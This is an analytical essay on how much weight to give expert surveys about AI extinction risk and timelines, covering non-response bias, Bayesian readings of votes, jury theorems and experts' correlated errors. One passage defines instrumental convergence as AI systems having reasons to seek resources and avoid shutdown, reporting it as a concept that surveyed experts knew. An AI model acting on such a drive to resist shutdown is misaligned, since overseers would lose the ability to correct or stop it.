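Superforecasters have a good record on short-term questions. AI researchers know the technology, and specialists in existential risk have spent the most time on the question of extinction. A reader has to decide which kind of expertise applies to predicting it.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 2022 forecasts of AI progress with what language models later scored on three tests. Domain experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did clearly better. That is a reason to prefer their forecasts on timelines, though not necessarily on extinction.

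AI researchers' views also differ by where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Staff at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

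The interviewees had several explanations for this:

- Company staff have watched the technology improve from the inside and seen earlier objections fail.
- Academic culture rewards scepticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- Believers tend to leave universities for the companies.
- Companies need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

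The first is a reason to trust the company staff more, and the last two are reasons to discount what they say. If the second is right, some academics may also believe more than they admit.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. They say that the sample wasn't random and that they make no claim about a consensus.

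Even a survey with a clear rule for whom to invite leaves some experts out. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six leading AI venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish at those conferences might well have answered differently about extinction, so the 38% applies to authors at the six venues, not to everyone who studies AI.

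### Do people who know more worry more?

One might try to settle the matter by listening to the experts who know the arguments best. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

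Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The pattern was similar for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

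Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, learning about the research would make people more concerned, and a survey of better-informed researchers would find more concern. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. If that is why the better-informed are more concerned, giving their answers extra weight would bias the result.

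In an experiment within Field's survey, participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and even very different texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge changes minds, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading teaches people little.

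The correlation is also weak. Between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement with the statement about overstated risks, it was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A handful of people may have produced much of this correlation. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. If these seven were two standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, their strong rejection of the statement would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

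The most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from not knowing how the technology works. Neither inference is safe without evidence about whether the participants' views or their knowledge came first.

The AI Impacts survey has the same ambiguity in a much larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little about them gave 5%. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and don't choose between them. A better test would be to randomly assign researchers to a full course on the arguments for and against, then compare their views with those of a control group months later.

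### The 85% who didn't answer

The people who answer may differ from those who don't. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In principle, the missing 85% could believe anything. If a fraction *r* of the people invited answer, and a share *s* of those hold a view, the share *S* among everyone invited must satisfy

*r* × *s* ≤ *S* ≤ *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that no non-respondent holds the view, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. Here are the approximate limits for several surveys of AI researchers:

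| Survey and answer | Response rate | Share of respondents | Possible share of all invited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2023: at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 15% | 38% | 5.7% to 90.7% |
| Field: researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 10% | 77% | 7.7% to 97.7% |
| NLP researchers, 2022: a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 5.2% | 36% | 1.9% to 96.7% |
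| University College London: existential risk is the top worry | 4% | 3% | 0.1% to 96.1% |

These limits are correct but nearly useless, because they allow for response patterns that nobody expects. The true share in the AI Impacts survey could be 5.7% only if every researcher who saw at least a 10% chance answered and about one in ten of the others did. It could be 90.7% only if every researcher who saw less than a 10% chance answered and one in 16 of the others did.

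It is more useful to ask how strongly people's views affected their decision to answer. If those who hold the view were *k* times as likely to answer as those who don't, the true share is

*S* = *s* / (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

The 38% becomes 29% if *k* is 1.5, 23% if *k* is 2, and 17% if *k* is 3. If the worried were less likely to answer, the true share is above 38%.

A debate below Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was in effect about the size of *k*. A commenter called lilly noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey. Paul Christiano replied that even a threefold difference in response rates would only cut a share of 40% to about 20%, and that he would be surprised by a twofold one. He thought the true share might be 30% or 50%, which implies a difference of about 1.5 times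 in either direction. Lilly is right that a higher response rate would help, since 60% would narrow the limits on the 38% to between 23% and 63%. A low rate makes a large bias possible, but the evidence from 2023 suggests that the bias was much smaller than the worst case.

**Payment.** AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. In a pilot, people whom it offered money were much more likely to answer than people whom it didn't. Money attracts people who don't care about the topic, which should weaken the link between views and answering. (Paying more may not help. Grace said that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.)

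The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients could still recognise the organisers or follow links to earlier surveys, so some probably guessed that the survey would ask about risk. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% finished.

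Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't answered. They write that most groups responded at similar rates, which slightly overstates the similarity. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to answer, and people in Asia 84%. These gaps matter less because the groups gave similar answers. The median probability given for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, and 59% of highly cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia probably lowered the overall figures.

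Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject. Even if all of them were among the 38%, excluding them would lower that share only to 31% of the remaining respondents.

Some researchers declined the survey because of their views, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons. Of the 12 who replied, two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts suggests that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, although 12 people are far too few to tell. If that estimate is right, and all of those people would have answered below the 10% threshold, the 38% would fall to 35%.

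The claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is less secure. 58% of respondents gave that answer, but it would not be the majority view among everyone invited if people who held it were only 1.4 times as likely to take part as the others. Christiano considered a difference of about that size plausible. AI Impacts replies to this sort of worry that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. That is good evidence that the survey wasn't full of campaigners, since someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to answer a survey because of it. But it doesn't show what people who never opened the email think. AI Impacts could find out more by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and following up with phone calls and much larger payments.

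### Where the "4%" comes from

Critics of the 2022 survey often cite a response rate of 4%. Sundin (2023) uses it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* to dismiss the widely quoted claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. AI Impacts invited 4,271 people and 738 responded, but only 162 answered the question about losing control of AI, which is 3.8% of those invited.

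The division is correct, but the result isn't a response rate, because AI Impacts gave this question to a random subset of respondents. Most of the 738 never saw it, so they couldn't have refused to answer it. If AI Impacts had written ten versions of the question and given each respondent one, the "response rate" for each version would have been below 2%, even if every respondent had answered. The random assignment didn't depend on anyone's views, so it can't create the bias that makes non-response a problem.

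The official 17% response rate for the 2022 survey is somewhat too high for this purpose, because only 536 of the 738 respondents finished, or about 12.5% of the people invited. Some of the others may have quit because they disliked the questions, and a random draw can't correct for that. This problem was much smaller in 2023, when nearly all respondents finished.

Sundin's other objection is stronger. The respondents had all published at one of two machine learning conferences, so "AI researchers" was too broad a name for them. The 2023 survey added four more venues, and respondents from the new venues gave similar answers to respondents from the original two.

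According to AI Impacts, it was the University College London survey that had a 4% response rate. Anyone who rejects the 2022 result because of its supposed 4% response rate should be at least as wary of the University College London survey's 3% figure for existential risk.

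## Treat the experts' verdicts as evidence

Suppose a reader has checked the question and the sample, and is left with a count: 60 experts said yes and 40 said no. The reader can treat those votes as evidence, much like the results of 100 medical tests, and work out how far they should shift an opinion held before seeing them. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

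odds after the votes = odds before the votes × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of these votes if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. If a 60–40 split is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the split is not evidence for or against the claim.

### Count the margin, not the share

Assume that each expert gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether or not the claim is true, and that the experts' errors are independent. Each yes then multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*), and each no divides them by the same number. Yes and no votes cancel in pairs, so only the majority's margin *m* is left:

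likelihood ratio = (*r* / (1 − *r*))ᵐ

For experts who are right 60% of the time, each vote of margin multiplies the odds by 1.5:

| Vote | Margin | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–4 | 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 2% |
| 12–0 | 12 | 130 | 99.2% | 57% |
| 507–493 | 14 | 292 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 60–40 | 20 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 97% |

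The 6–4 and 60–40 votes have the same share, but the first hardly moves a reader who starts at 1%, while the second nearly convinces them. The comparison of 12–0 with 507–493 comes from *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004). The 50.7% majority is stronger evidence than the unanimous jury because its margin is larger by two votes. List also calculates that if jurors were right 60% of the time and the defendant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being guilty before the vote, a court that wanted to be 99% sure would need a margin of 29 votes. That is every vote on a jury of 29 but only 52.5% of the votes on a jury of 600.

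This assumes that the reader knows *r*. If the reader doesn't, the share does matter, because it is evidence about how good the experts are. A 12–0 vote suggests that they are right far more than 60% of the time, and a 507–493 vote suggests that they are barely better than chance. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start with all levels of competence equally likely and find that the probability that the majority is right then depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin. If *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, a reader who starts at 50% should go to 99.99% after the 12–0 vote, about 98% after the 60–40 vote, and only 67% after the 507–493 vote.

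### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a result about groups like these that is now known as the jury theorem. It applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With *r* = 0.6, that chance is about 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101.

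The mathematics is sound, but it implies that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right, which should make a reader suspicious of the assumptions. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents. If each had a 55% chance of being right about some yes-or-no question, and their errors were independent, the chance that most of them were wrong would be below one in ten million. Nobody should be that confident in a majority opinion about the future of AI.

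One weak point is independence, since experts read the same papers and talk to each other. *The Crowd Classification Problem* reports that discussion also tends to enlarge the majority, whether or not it is right. The other weak point is competence. If the evidence on a question is misleading, each expert may be right only 45% of the time, and then the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

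Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are in tension. Roughly, the experts' errors are independent only if we hold fixed everything that could mislead them all, including the evidence they share. But then we can no longer assume that each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, because the shared evidence may be misleading.

### When a majority counts against a claim

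The margin rule also assumes that experts are equally reliable whether the claim is true or false. Often they aren't. Suppose 90% of experts would say yes to a claim if it were true, and 70% would say yes even if it were false, perhaps because the claim sounds plausible. A survey then finds 75 yes votes out of 100. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, while each no multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. In total,

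(0.9 / 0.7)⁷⁵ × (0.1 / 0.3)²⁵ ≈ 1 / 5,500

So a three-to-one majority for the claim is evidence against it by about 5,500 to 1, because 75% is much closer to the 70% we'd expect if the claim were false than to the 90% we'd expect if it were true. With these rates, the survey supports the claim only if there are at least 82 yes votes.

This can happen even when every expert is more often right than wrong. If 90% would say yes to a true claim and 40% to a false one, a 30–20 vote in favour is evidence against the claim by about 100,000 to 1. List proves more generally that when experts recognise truths more reliably than falsehoods, a fixed margin of yes votes over no votes is weaker evidence for a claim in a larger group, and eventually becomes evidence against it.

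Small errors in guessing the rates can reverse the conclusion. In a 2022 survey, 36% of NLP researchers agreed that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century. We can treat this result as 118 independent votes out of 327. If we expected 36% to agree in a world heading for such a catastrophe and 30% otherwise, the survey would favour catastrophe by 16 to 1. If we expected 40% and 35%, it would count against catastrophe by about 2.6 to 1. I doubt that anyone could defend one pair of guesses over the other. It isn't clear that the two rates in a pair should differ at all, since an event decades away may have had little influence on what researchers thought in 2022.

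### Asking experts how others will vote

We have no record from which to estimate these rates for a one-off question. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that if the rates were known, we could find the answer just by checking which possible world matches the observed vote. It proposes estimating the rates by asking the voters to predict each other's votes.

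*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) turns this idea into a rule: choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this expect to be in the minority because they realize that many others don't. So the average prediction for "yes" is higher than its actual share of the vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

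Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the people who get Philadelphia wrong are about as confident as those who get it right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the truth, even if every voter reasons perfectly. They construct a model of the Philadelphia question and one of a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is):

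| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence that they are right | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence that they are right | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share voting yes | 81% | 42% |

A pollster who saw only the votes and the confidence couldn't tell the two questions apart, because they differ in how people would have voted if the correct answer had been different. A yes vote of 67% is low in the Philadelphia model, where 95% would say yes if the city were the capital, but high in the Columbia model, where only 17% would say yes if it were not. Voters' predictions of the vote reveal this difference. Each prediction is an average of the vote shares expected under the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each answer is. An answer gets more votes when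 it is correct than when it is not, so the average prediction of the correct answer's share is too low.

The method also worked on real people's answers. Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The art questions are a real case in which a minority vote for an answer should count as evidence for it. When asked whether a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, and a majority of the panel said yes only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, which meant the vote counted that shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect accepted a high price once about 25%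 of the panel had voted for it.

#### Does it work for forecasts?

Later tests on future events found much smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with majority voting and with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. These are the shares of events that each predicted correctly:

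| Events and forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 American football games, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US elections, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method beat the majority each time, but in basketball the advantage was 6.5 games out of 465, which could easily be luck. When everyone's football predictions counted, not just the best scorers', the method did worse than the majority. Even the earlier evidence is disputed. According to the abstract of *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, the method beat all the alternatives, but Rutchick and colleagues say it lost to a plain majority in the same study.

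We should expect the method to do less well on forecasts, because nobody knows who will win on Sunday in the way that some people know about Harrisburg. Prelec and colleagues say that the method finds the answer that best fits the voters' evidence, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". For a question about AI in 2060, the method would give a verdict on today's evidence, without a probability.

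Someone could still try the surprisingly popular method on existing surveys. Only 17% of the NLP researchers agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough, far fewer than they had predicted, so "disagree" was both the popular and the surprisingly popular answer. LEAP also collected predictions of how its panelists will vote, but the votes are not due until 2030.

### How shares have fared against the truth

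In computer simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, and a 55% majority did little better than chance. These results don't justify reading the share as a probability in general, because the match depends on how the researchers drew the voting rates at random and is looser in real records.

Some of the best evidence about experts' accuracy comes from replications, which repeat published experiments with new participants to see whether the effect appears again. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects in which researchers forecast the results of 103 replications. The average forecast was a 61% chance of success. When each forecast is rounded to a yes or no, an average of 66% of the researchers expected success. Only 49% of the findings replicated, so the researchers were too optimistic, and the share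 who expected success was further from the truth than the average forecast.

By one measure, though, the share did better. Gordon and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.39 for the share and 0.42 for the average credence. I wouldn't read much into this, because absolute error rewards rounding 60% up to 100%, as in the volcano example.

The group's verdicts were also lopsided. Counting an average credence of at least 50% as a prediction of success gives this record:

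| Survey's verdict | Replicated | Didn't replicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will replicate (81 findings) | 48 | 33 |
| Won't replicate (22 findings) | 2 | 20 |

A verdict of "will replicate" was only about 1.5 times as common for findings that replicated as for those that didn't. "Won't replicate" was more than nine times as common for the failures. So the researchers' doubt was strong evidence and their approval was weak, much like the invented experts who said yes to 70% of false claims. (Some of the replications may have been too small to detect a real effect, in which case approval was worth a little more than these numbers suggest.)

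The survey was right about 66% of the findings, and prediction markets, in which the same researchers bet on the results, were right about 73%. Simple rules sometimes did as well or better. In the project on psychology papers, the survey was right 58% of the time, but someone who said "won't replicate" every time would have been right in 62.5% of cases. Findings with strong original evidence, meaning a *p*-value of 0.005 or below (chance alone would rarely produce such a result), replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%, so a rule based only on the *p*-value would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets.

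The optimism has persisted. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of 28 classic findings replicated, while the survey predicted 65% and the markets 70%. The survey and the markets each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, only two more than someone who always predicted success. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the markets' opening prices, which were based on *p*-values, classified 76% of the claims correctly, and the prices after trading classified 69% correctly.

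Researchers probably know something beyond the *p*-value, but how much is unclear. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate correctly predicted whether studies would replicate 59% of the time from a description of the finding, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict results at all for new hypotheses, which have no earlier *p*-value to consult, though it covered only 22 of them.

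If 66% of researchers expect a psychology finding to replicate, a reader has reason to put the probability nearer 50%. But the correction differs between fields. In the psychology project, the average credence was 55% and the replication rate was 37.5%, while for social science papers from *Science* and *Nature* the two figures were almost the same, at about 60% and 62%. None of these projects shows how to correct the share of AI researchers who hold a view.

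### What about a 95% consensus?

Some shares are so high that arguing about the correction seems pointless. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that outsiders can treat a scientific claim as settled if at least about 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as an established fact and their community is large and diverse. One such claim is that DNA is a double helix. He supports the standard mainly by arguing that no claim that met it has later been overturned. He also thinks outsiders do better to look for such a consensus than to judge the technical evidence themselves.

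This is a better argument than multiplying together the evidence from each vote. If experts were independent and each right 60% of the time, a 95–5 vote would favour the claim by about 7 quadrillion to 1, which isn't credible. Vickers relies instead on the track record of strong consensus as a whole. Suppose 20% of true claims in a field eventually reach this level of agreement, but only 0.1% of false ones do. The consensus then has a likelihood ratio of 200, enough to raise a reader's probability for the claim from 50% to 99.5%, however much the scientists influenced each other. The low figure for false claims is plausible in a field where people build their reputations by refuting widely held views.

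The obvious objection is that scientists have agreed on false things before. Many geologists in the early twentieth century rejected the idea that continents move. A defender of expert consensus can reply that the rejection was never close to 95% worldwide, and that doubting a theory is different from regarding its opposite as established. That may well be right, but nobody polled the geologists, so historians have to reconstruct the level of agreement. Knowing that a consensus failed, they may be too quick to decide it was never solid.

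A clean record also proves less than it seems to, because even if none of 60 clear and independent historical cases had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Recent claims have also had little time to fail. And the 95% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a claim with 94% agreement is probably in much the same position. I think these objections count more against the word "settled" than against the advice, since a consensus of this kind is still the best evidence most outsiders will get.

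None of this applies to a forecast that 60% of experts endorse, because calling something an established fact is a much stronger statement than calling it likely. If 95% of scientists have a credence of at least 0.99, the average credence of the whole group can't be below 94%, but if 60% of experts merely think an event more likely than not, the group's average can be as low as 30%.

The accuracy of forecasts also has a limit that judgments about existing facts don't. When 40 dermatologists diagnosed the same skin lesions, they were almost always right when nearly all of them agreed. Fantasy football experts also tend to agree almost unanimously, but even then they are right only about 60% of the time. A lesion is already malignant or benign when dermatologists examine it, but the result of a game is still uncertain when experts predict it, and adding more experts can't remove that uncertainty.

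No record shows that 60% majorities on long-range forecasts are usually right. Such majorities probably occur nearly as often for forecasts that fail as for those that come true. If they occurred for 12% of the forecasts that came true and 10% of those that failed, a reader who gave a forecast a 50% chance should raise that to about 55% on learning that 60% of experts endorse it.

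## Allow for errors the experts share

The calculations with votes and margins assumed that experts make mistakes independently, which they rarely do. If 60 experts say yes because they all trust the same flawed study, their votes provide little more evidence than the study does, and asking another thousand people who trust it won't help.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose some experts estimate the year in which AI will reach a milestone. Each answer contains a common error, which pushes everyone the same way, and an individual error, which differs from person to person. When a pollster averages the answers, the individual errors partly cancel, because some people are too early and others too late. The common error stays. If *B* is the variance of the common error and *E* the variance of the individual errors, the expected squared error of an average of *n* answers is

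*B* + *E*/*n*

Take a typical common error of 10 years and a typical individual error of 30 years. One expert will then typically be off by about 32 years, an average of ten experts by 14 years, and an average of 100 by 10.4 years. An average of 2,778, the number of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, will still be off by 10 years. (Misleading wording is one source of common error, since everyone who gets the question gets the same push.)

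The spread of experts' answers depends only on their individual errors, not on errors they share, so wide disagreement doesn't show that they think independently. If every respondent had named a date 20 years later, they would disagree exactly as much as before, but the average would be 20 years later. A narrow confidence band doesn't rule out a shared error either. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrower band around their 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to the larger sample, not to converging views.

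We can see a shared error only once the answer is known. If the experts' errors were independent and their estimates centred on the truth, about half the estimates would turn out too high and half too low. When nearly all of them fall on the same side of the truth, the experts shared an error.

### How many experts is a survey worth?

The *effective number of experts* is how many independent experts would carry as much information as the group. If all *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *c*, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), it is

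*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

In the example above, *c* is the common part of the variance divided by the total, or 100/1,000 = 0.1.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 2,778 experts | Upper limit (1/*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many people answer, the effective number never exceeds 1/*c*. The AI Impacts survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. If the correlation is 0.1, the effective number rose only from 9.9 to 10.0.

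The formula comes from a model that the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985. In it, a reader with no prior opinion receives numerical estimates whose errors follow bell curves with known correlations. An effective number of ten means that the average of all the estimates is as precise as the average of ten independent estimates of the same quality.

Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts about AI, and 0.1 is only an illustration. A pollster could estimate it from enough resolved questions. For a large group, the correlation *c* is roughly the squared error of the average answer divided by the average squared error of the individual answers. If *c* is 0.1, the group's average is typically about a third as far off as one member's answer. If the average were half as far off, *c* would be 0.25, and no survey of these people could be more informative than asking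 four independent experts.

### Ten effective experts are not ten votes

Putting the effective number into the margin rule, as if there were ten independent votes, would be a mistake. The formula for the effective number describes the precision of an average, and yes-or-no votes behave differently when the experts share misleading evidence.

In a hypothetical field, the evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. Each expert has a 70% chance of being right when it does and a 30% chance when it doesn't. A single expert is then right 62% of the time, the majority of 11 experts about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 80%. Adding more experts cannot raise this above 80%, because it only makes the majority more likely to choose the answer the evidence points to, which is wrong 20% of the time.

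In this example, even 100 yes votes out of 100 can't favour the claim by more than 4 to 1 (0.8/0.2), because there is a one in five chance that the evidence has misled everybody. A reader who started at 50% should therefore move to 80%. Counting the experts as a smaller number of independent ones would overstate the evidence. The votes have a correlation of about 0.11, so 100 experts count as 8.5 independent ones. Eight independent experts who are each right 62% of the time, and who all said yes, would favour the claim by about 50 to 1, which would move the same reader to 98%.

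Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved this kind of limit in 2004 for jurors who all see the same evidence. Such a jury can't do better than someone who interprets the evidence as well as possible. Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a jury theorem that allows for questions on which most people tend to be wrong. The average accuracy of a group still rises with its size, but towards the chance that the question isn't one of those, rather than towards 100%. This is more believable than the result of Condorcet's original theorem, in which 2,778 researchers who were each slightly better than chance were almost never wrong as a group.

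Krishna Ladha asked in 1992 how much correlation a majority can tolerate. He proved that the majority is sure to do at least as well as a typical member if the average correlation between votes is low enough. For a large group whose members are each right with probability *r*, the limit is

((*r* − 0.5) / *r*)²

The limit is only about 0.03 for experts who are right 60% of the time, and 0.11 for those who are right 75% of the time. Above the limit, the majority may still do better, as in the example, but Ladha's result no longer guarantees it. So the guarantee is weakest on hard questions, where people most want to rely on how many experts agree.

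### Why experts make the same mistakes

In 2009 the psychologists Stephen Broomell and David Budescu built a model of why experts' judgments correlate. In the model, each judge combines several cues, such as test results or trends. The correlation between two judges depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with each other, how much the judges' cues overlap, how the judges weight them, and how consistent the judges are. The correlation between cues was central. Two forecasters may reach similar conclusions even if one looks at benchmark scores and the other at company revenue, because both numbers rise when AI models improve.

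Some of this correlation is harmless, since two good experts will often agree because both are often right. Only the correlation between their errors reduces the value of a second opinion. If judges are inconsistent, the noise in their answers also makes the group's reasoning look more diverse than it is.

**Shared evidence** is probably the largest source of correlated errors about AI. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would manage by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. All three groups probably started from that number and roughly doubled it, despite their very different knowledge.

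Experts' forecasts also differ with where they trained. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and the same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Both groups contained hundreds of people, yet whatever the right date is, at least one group's average is off by five and a half years or more. Recruiting more people with the same background wouldn't bring that average any closer.

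Experts' employers and incentives can bias a whole sample in one direction. Colleagues at an AI company see the same internal results, and many own shares in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That concern is reasonable, but overrepresenting optimists would make forecasts too early. Most recent forecasts have been too late, so either this bias is small or something stronger has outweighed it.

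Experts also read each other's estimates. Suppose 100 researchers and one famous colleague each make an independent estimate, all equally accurate, and the 100 then move halfway towards the colleague's. Averaging the 100 revised estimates is only about as precise as averaging four of the original ones, because every revised estimate contains half of the famous colleague's error. Each researcher was sensible to defer, since doing so makes their own estimate more accurate on average. But a pollster who treats the revised estimates as independent counts the colleague's opinion 100 times and overstates how precise the average is.

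AI researchers may defer less than this, or at least less accurately. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although their forecasts were decades apart. Many evidently don't know what their colleagues think, but they can still share an error by deferring to an imagined consensus.

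### Agreement from different evidence

Agreement counts for more when experts reach it by different routes, and the formula shows how much this can matter. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,000 experts is worth about ten independent ones, and doubling the group adds almost nothing. But if a second group of 1,000 relies on different evidence, and its errors are unrelated to the first group's, the two groups together are worth about 20. Even ten people from the second group would add about five.

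Such groups are hard to find for AI timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of forecasters and concludes that they have different weaknesses and that none seems especially reliable. Every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years, but they had all seen the same models come out, so the shared shift is weaker evidence than five independent shifts would be.

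Grace and colleagues list some forecasts that allow a rough comparison. Those based on judgment gave median dates between 2039 and 2060 for general or transformative AI, and the HLMI forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 surveys fall in the same range. Forecasts from explicit models were much further apart. One that compares computers with brains gave 2052, one based on emulating a whole brain gave 2064, two gave dates after 2100, and one that counts the insights still needed gave a date after 3000. The people making judgment-based forecasts could read each other's work and follow the same news, whereas the models started from different premises. Some of the models may be bad, but the agreement between the judgment-based forecasts is still weaker evidence than it would be if the models had produced the same dates.

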